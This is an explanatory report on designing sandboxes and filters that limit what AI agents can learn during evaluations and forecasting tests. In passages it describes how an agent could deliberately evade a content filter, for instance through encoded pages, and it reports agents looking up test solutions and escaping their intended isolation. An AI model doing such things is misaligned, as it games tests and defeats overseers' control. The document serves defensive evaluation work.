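Theory gives reason to expect some leaks even with a filter on every route. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) argues that people can assemble forbidden material from permitted pieces. In its example, a user asks a chatbot for several ordinary functions in separate conversations and combines them into ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. No single answer is objectionable, so a filter that checks answers one at a time allows them all. The paper calls such requests "Mosaic Prompts" and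 concludes that no filter can guarantee safety without severely limiting the model's usefulness.

An agent could do the same with web pages. Suppose one page states that the laboratory's compound melts 20 °C higher than a related one, without giving either temperature. Another page gives the related compound's melting point as 123 °C and doesn't mention the laboratory's compound. Either page alone reveals little about the answer, but together they give 143 °C. Two pages can therefore leak much more together than the sum of what each would leak alone.

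The filter could check each new page together with everything the agent has already read. It would have to detect every combination the agent might, so it would need to be about as good at reasoning as the agent. It would also have to block the harmless page about the related compound whenever the agent had already seen the other page.

A second argument concerns computing power. Ball and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, there are significant computational barriers to filtering both a language model's prompts and its answers. They argue that developers can't make a model safe by leaving all judgment about harm to a separate filter.

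If someone publishes the answer key in a code that takes an hour to break, a filter that has one second per page can't decode it, but an agent with a command line can work on it for the full hour. The filter could block anything that looks encoded, but the publisher could then hide the message in ordinary-looking sentences.

Both arguments show that a filter can't be guaranteed to work. They are weaker evidence of how often one fails in practice, because they depend on someone trying to get past it. Most of the leaks in the earlier experiments were accidental. The people who uploaded test questions to Hugging Face had no reason to encode them, and nobody put a related headline beside an old article to help a forecasting model. A capable agent could evade a filter deliberately, for instance by asking an outside service to return a page in encoded form, but it would need to know about the filter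 and have a reason to evade it.

An imperfect filter can therefore reduce leakage considerably. In the example with four temperatures, the snippet leaked 1.15 bits. If a filter removes such snippets 90% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from their absence, the average leakage falls to about 0.12 bits. The agent's chance of answering correctly falls from 85% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing.

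The operator can also measure how often the filter makes mistakes. Ma and colleagues looked at both the leaks their filters missed and the legitimate results they removed. The laboratory could run a similar check by mixing pages with invented answer keys into a set of harmless chemistry pages and counting the mistakes of each kind. It could loosen the filter if it removed too many harmless pages, or tighten it if it let too many keys through.

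Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a matter of computer security, where people often have to manage risks they can't eliminate. They suggest access controls and user monitoring. For an agent, that would mean limiting which sources it can reach and recording what it reads.

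## How should a sandbox for a capable agent limit what it can learn?

An operator can choose from five basic designs to limit an agent's sources. They range from no network connection to access to the whole web except for the sites on a denylist, with the operator logging what the agent reads. Under all five, the agent can still use supplied files, what it remembers from training and its own inferences, so the table covers only information from outside the sandbox.

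| Design | What the operator can count on | What can still arrive | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | No page arrives during the task | Nothing | All research, and any software not installed beforehand |
| Allowlist | Nothing arrives from an unlisted host | Anything on a listed host, including strangers' uploads | Useful sites that nobody listed |
| Frozen snapshot | The pages never change, and none is newer than its capture | Whatever the pages contained when captured | Newer pages, and pages nobody captured |
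| Content filter on the live web | Every page goes through a check first | Whatever the filter misjudges | Harmless pages that the filter refuses |
| Open web with a denylist and logs | Listed addresses stay closed, and a record exists of the rest | Every unlisted copy | Very little |

### Working offline

In December 2025, after its search for cheating, CAISI published a new network policy for its tests. Coding tests now run fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, agents can install software packages and open named domains.

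The policy follows from how agents had been using the internet, which was mostly to install packages. In the cybersecurity tests they also read documentation, consulted "cheat sheets" for programming languages, and looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers that helps break some codes. For tasks an agent can solve entirely offline, CAISI reasons that the risk of cheating outweighs the value of a connection. Other tasks need the full internet, or give a more realistic picture of a model's best performance with it. CAISI plans to keep monitoring what agents try to reach, in case the policy is too strict or too loose.

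An offline coding test works only if the evaluator installs every necessary package beforehand, in a version that doesn't contain the solution. The evaluator also has to turn off any search tool that the model's developer runs on its own servers, because its traffic never passes through the sandbox.

Evaluators who give agents different access to information get scores that aren't comparable. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It noticed this only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted, since the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow internet access.

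Going offline reduces an agent's performance more on research tasks. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave agents built on eight recent models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, with and without tools for reading older material. They scored the forecasts on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The tools raised all eight agents' scores, by 3.4 points on average. That is a large share of the agents' lead over the 50-point baseline, because even the best scored only 57 to 58. The agents that read the most pages gained the most, while Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained 2.4 points.

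### Allowlists and hosts that accept uploads

An allowlist fails more safely than a denylist because it blocks every site that isn't on it. If a stranger posts the laboratory's answer key on a new site, an allowlist blocks that site even if nobody notices it. Evaluation software supports allowlists well. For example, CAISI points to Inspect, a framework for running AI tests, whose sandbox lets an evaluator specify which domains a model may reach.

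But an allowlist approves whole hosts rather than individual pages, so it doesn't control what users upload to an approved host. Anybody can put a copy of the answer key on GitHub, in a public package collection or on a question-and-answer site. One of the allowlists that Han and colleagues tried had a single entry, Hugging Face, which was the site with the leaked test answers.

A single upload site can add more risk than all the other entries on an allowlist together. Suppose an allowlist has 20 hosts, and each independently has a 1% chance of carrying a copy of the key. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the laboratory adds a code-sharing site with a 50% chance, the total rises to about 59%.

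CAISI's policy for cybersecurity tests has this weakness too, since anyone can publish a package. FactorDB is a subtler case. If a hacking problem depends on factorising a large number, someone who solved it earlier may have submitted the factors, and an agent can then look them up instead of working them out. CAISI counts using FactorDB as legitimate, presumably because human competitors use it too.

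If the gateway decrypts traffic, an operator can allow particular paths instead of a whole domain. For packages, the operator can set up a private collection with only the packages and versions the task needs. Somebody then has to maintain the collection, and the agent can't install an unusual package that isn't in it.

The allowlist must also cover every route, including the command line and any search that the model provider runs.

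### How to freeze part of the web

A frozen snapshot is a fixed, dated collection of pages that an agent searches in place of the live web. It suits tasks that need research but not current information. The laboratory could collect chemistry handbooks and journal articles, search the whole collection for its answer key before the test, and remove every copy it finds. It can't do that with the live web, which may change between the search and the test.

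The best-known snapshots come from forecasting. In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) gave agents hundreds of questions about past events, each with its own set of stored web pages. Their company, FutureSearch, collects the pages while the outcome is still unknown. It sends research agents to find everything they can about a question, typically 10,000 to 20,000 URLs, and stores the text. Most of it is news, with some datasets, government filings and analysts' reports.

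The second edition has 1,417 questions and about 10,100 pages for each. Its agents search the pages with a system called RetroSearch, which FutureSearch designed to resemble Google as closely as possible:

1. It runs the agent's query through a live Google search.
2. It looks up each result in its stored pages and other archives.
3. It removes any result for which it has no stored copy.
4. A simple language model writes a new snippet from the stored text.
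5. The agent receives the results in Google's usual format.

The agent therefore never sees today's text, but the order of the results can still give it clues about later events. El Lahib and colleagues note that FutureSearch acknowledges this possible bias. The live search also makes runs harder to repeat, because the same query can return different pages a month later.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search with a database of about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums on the discussion site Reddit, dated January 2024 to January 2026. They come from a public archive that stores posts in monthly files nobody changes afterwards, so a post stays as it was even if its author later edits or deletes it. Each item has an exact creation time. Whenever an agent searches or opens a post, the database returns only items created before the cutoff set for the agent's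 question, and no request from the agent can loosen this check.

Limiting what an agent can reach does not affect what the model already remembers. The questions in the second edition of Bench to the Future date from October 2025, but Claude Opus 4.7's training data ran to January 2026. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model appeared to use knowledge from after the questions' date in its forecasts. Every model had the same stored pages, so the leak came from Opus 4.7 itself.

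### What a snapshot leaves out

A snapshot limits an agent's research to what somebody thought to collect. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that collecting the right pages takes a lot of work, even for a fixed list of questions. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with answers, but no record of which pages support those answers. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model search for the pages. It gave no usable evidence for 124 questions. For another 137, the researchers couldn't download at least one of the pages, in some cases because o3 had invented the address.

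Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions, and 830 passed. To make the right pages hard to find, the researchers added others that came up in related searches, which brought the collection to 100,195 documents. About a third of the original questions had been dropped, and they may well include many of the hardest to research.

The collection was good enough for the remaining questions. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of them correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents. When it had to find the documents itself, it answered 14.6% correctly with simple keyword search and 35.4% with a better search model. An operator who builds a snapshot therefore also has to build a good search tool, or the test will mostly measure the quality of the search tool.

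The researchers also tested whether 100,000 documents are too few by adding nearly 9.7 million others. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better search model but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. They conclude that the smaller collection is large enough for comparing systems, but they tried the larger one with only two weak agents.

Gaps in coverage can also distort which questions a test includes. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 settled yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket and ended with 216. They removed some to balance the topics and the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, but first they kept only questions on which Reddit had strong evidence beforehand. An AI model that had been given the outcome judged this by scoring how well the posts supported it. Questions on which Reddit users had been confidently wrong were therefore less likely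 to be kept, which probably makes searching Reddit look more useful than it was.

A snapshot also goes out of date. The Reddit archive ends on 31 January 2026, so agents had to forecast questions that closed later without any newer Reddit posts. Half of the questions closed 23 days or more after the last post an agent could read.

Researchers haven't settled how closely results from a snapshot match those from the live web. Wildman and colleagues found that their snapshot results were comparable to forecasts made with live internet access on questions that were still open. But FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, built both the test and some of the agents that do well on it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says that agreement with live performance still needs direct validation.

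### Adding the live web back

Wang and colleagues combined a snapshot with a filtered live search to recover some of the missing coverage. Half the places in each list of results go to pages from an offline archive and half to pages from the live web. Before the agent sees a live page, software removes menus and advertisements, and an AI reviewer removes leftovers such as lists of recommended articles. The reviewer then checks whether the remaining text was public before the cutoff, and withholds the whole page if any of that text is newer or if the reviewer can't tell.

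The reviewer never sees the question or the answer. The researchers contrast this with Agentic Time Machine, an earlier system whose filter knows the answer. That filter once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had turned out to be right. An agent could learn from what such a filter withholds, just as the laboratory's agent could learn the melting point from the one search that returned nothing.

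In the tests that used only the filtered web, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, including some harmless pages without a clear date. The researchers also had the same model review 3,087 pages more carefully. It reached the same decision on 95.7% of them and found that it had let through 14 (0.5%) that disclosed later information. A model checking its own work may repeat its mistakes, so the true number could be higher.

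Small error rates add up when an agent reads a lot. Ma and colleagues found later facts in 1.37% of the search results that had passed their filters. The agents that Liptay and colleagues tested looked at 50 to 300 snippets per question. At a 1.37% leak rate, if leaks were spread evenly and independently, an agent would have a 50% chance of seeing at least one in 50 snippets and a 98% chance in 300. Most later facts would have no bearing on the question, so the chance of a useful leak is much lower.

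An operator who gives an agent the open web with a denylist and logs relies more on instructions and on checking afterwards. CAISI found that its instructions had been part of the problem. It had never told agents that they couldn't look up solutions to the Cybench hacking problems. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, it had forbidden them to look up "additional vulnerability details", although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. The new rule allows the source code and forbids published analyses of the flaw. A reviewer reading the transcript can apply that distinction even when both are on GitHub, where a list of domains can't separate them. CAISI reports that the clearer rules also reduced false alarms in its automated review.

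### Files and version histories

An agent without network access can still find the answer on its own disk. Coding tests are especially prone to this because of Git, the usual system for tracking changes to software. An evaluator typically prepares a task by downloading a project and resetting it to the version that still had the bug. This restores the old files, but a hidden folder may still hold every later change, including the fix, which the agent can display with one command.

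CAISI recommends removing such histories, along with configuration files and other leftovers that reveal a solution. The safest method is to copy only the old version's files into a new folder. The agent then can't read the project's history, which programmers often use to understand why the code looks as it does. If that matters for the task, the evaluator can keep the history up to the bug and delete everything after it.

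The laboratory should also look for the answer key in its own materials. The grading script and a log from yesterday's run may both contain "143 °C". Grading outside the sandbox, after the agent has finished, keeps the script out of the agent's reach but does not remove the log.

The agents in *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) are harder to restrict because they have a command line and forecast events over a simulated three months, with new articles arriving every day. The researchers sorted 7.36 million news articles into folders by date. An agent can read only the files in its own workspace and in the folders up to the simulated day. The researchers also disabled web search and commands such as curl, which downloads pages. They used stored articles instead of a commercial search service because they had found problems with such services' date filters.

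### A forecasting test from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator in late 2026 wants to know how well an agent would have forecast the British economy that summer. One question from Wang and colleagues is whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The simulated date is 1 July, the day after the second quarter ended. The Office for National Statistics didn't publish the estimate until 13 August, so any page that reports it is a leak.

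The evaluator has no need for today's web and chooses a frozen snapshot. The table lists each way the answer could reach the agent.

| Channel | Control | What may be left |
|---|---|---|
| Trained memory | Use a model whose training data ended before July, and test what it knows | Later updates to the model; familiarity with the spring's news |
| The question itself | Write it from material published before July | Hints in which questions the evaluator chose |
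| Stored pages | Include only copies captured before July | Pages with a wrong capture date |
| Ranking and snippets | Rank the stored pages locally, and take excerpts from their text | Later associations in a ranking model trained after July |
| Network and built-in tools | Close all outside connections, and turn off the developer's own search | A tool that nobody knew about |
| Local files and histories | Supply only the task's files, without answers, logs or later versions | Data bundled with installed software |
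| Earlier runs | Start every run from a clean copy | Nothing, if the reset works |

Memory is the hardest to control because the evaluator can't inspect it directly. The evaluator can start with the developer's stated training cutoff, but some developers don't publish one, and asking the model doesn't help much. FutureSearch measured the cutoffs of three such models with questions about dated events, and two of the models had given cutoffs that were months off.

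FutureSearch examined Claude Opus 5 more closely because its training data ran to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions in the third edition of Bench to the Future. The model got none of five surprising events from May right, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest. It also expressed certainty less often than most of the other models, and its lead wasn't larger on the questions closest to its cutoff. FutureSearch found no sign that the model had learned the outcomes in training, but couldn't rule out that a model trained on more recent news searches more effectively. That possibility would remain in the British test as well.

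A model can still use its knowledge of later events when a question is disguised. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models, cites earlier work in which models kept this advantage after researchers removed the names. A better way to check for such knowledge is to ask the questions without giving the model any tools. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested this way scored 55.0, only 5 points above constant guessing, so it probably didn't remember many outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tests the measuring methods by planting later information in one of two otherwise matched models and checking whether the methods detect it. The measured effect rose steadily with the amount planted.

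The question can also reveal its answer. If the evaluator had chosen the threshold after seeing the August figure, they might have set it suspiciously close to that figure. Wang and colleagues set it by a fixed rule, here using the previous quarter's first estimate, though they acknowledge that some of their other questions were written with knowledge of the outcomes. Choosing only settled questions also gives a hint. If a question in a 2026 test asks whether something will happen before 2040 and is already settled, the answer must nearly always be yes.

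The evaluator can take pages from the same sources as Wang and colleagues, who used about 20.1 million news pages from a public crawl and the last version of each relevant Wikipedia article before July. They rely on the date when the crawler captured a page, which a website can't change afterwards. Their search ranks pages by how often words occur, using only counts from before July, so neither the order of results nor the excerpts reflect later events.

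The evaluator needs to check the local files separately. An economics package installed in September might include the August figure in its sample data. Installing only versions released before July would prevent this.

Before the real test, the evaluator can plant a fake page dated 14 August in the store, with an absurd growth figure such as 7.7%. If any tool returns it, the date check doesn't work. After the test, a reviewer can search the transcripts for facts from after 1 July and trace where each one came from.

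Such a test isn't cheap, but the evaluator can repeat it at any time on the same material. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts the cost of a forecast at about $1 with a leading model, or roughly $2,000 for 1,907 questions, and at more than $3 with the newest models at full effort. The evaluator should publish what remains in the table's last column along with the score, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends.

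### Choosing a design for each aim

If the operator only wants to avoid accidental exposure, as with the agent that books hotels, open web access with a denylist and logs is usually enough. The operator can use the logs to find addresses to add to the list. Stricter limits would make the agent worse at its job for little benefit.

To keep a test valid, the evaluator should use the most restrictive sandbox in which an honest agent can still do the task. A programming problem rarely needs more than the files and packages that come with it. A research question needs documents, which a snapshot can supply if somebody has checked that they contain enough evidence. When the test is about using the live web, the evaluator has to combine a filter, a denylist and a review of the transcripts. A few leaks are then tolerable, as long as the evaluator estimates how many there are and corrects the score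 for them.

A high-stakes secret needs a different approach, because even one leak may be unacceptable. If the secret is private, such as a password or an unpublished measurement, the operator can keep it off every system the agent can reach.

Dangerous knowledge that is already public is much harder to keep from an agent. Cutting off the network removes the largest source, and the operator can screen a small snapshot far more thoroughly than the web. But an ordinary model may have learned the material in training or be able to work it out, so the operator would also need a model whose developer had filtered its training data. If the agent's job requires the live web, none of the five designs can guarantee that the knowledge stays out of reach, and the operator has to decide whether the job is worth that risk.

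### Testing the enforcement

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents in an evaluation at OpenAI the month before had got beyond their intended isolation. An operator therefore has to check a sandbox's policy and its enforcement separately.

Someone can check the policy by asking what a stranger could upload to each allowed host, then doing the same for the files and built-in tools. To check the enforcement, someone has to try to break the rules from inside the sandbox. The laboratory should request a harmless test page at a forbidden address through the search tool, the fetch tool, the package installer and the command line, and confirm that all four requests fail. It should repeat this test after every software update and keep the gateway's logs on a machine that the agent can't reach.
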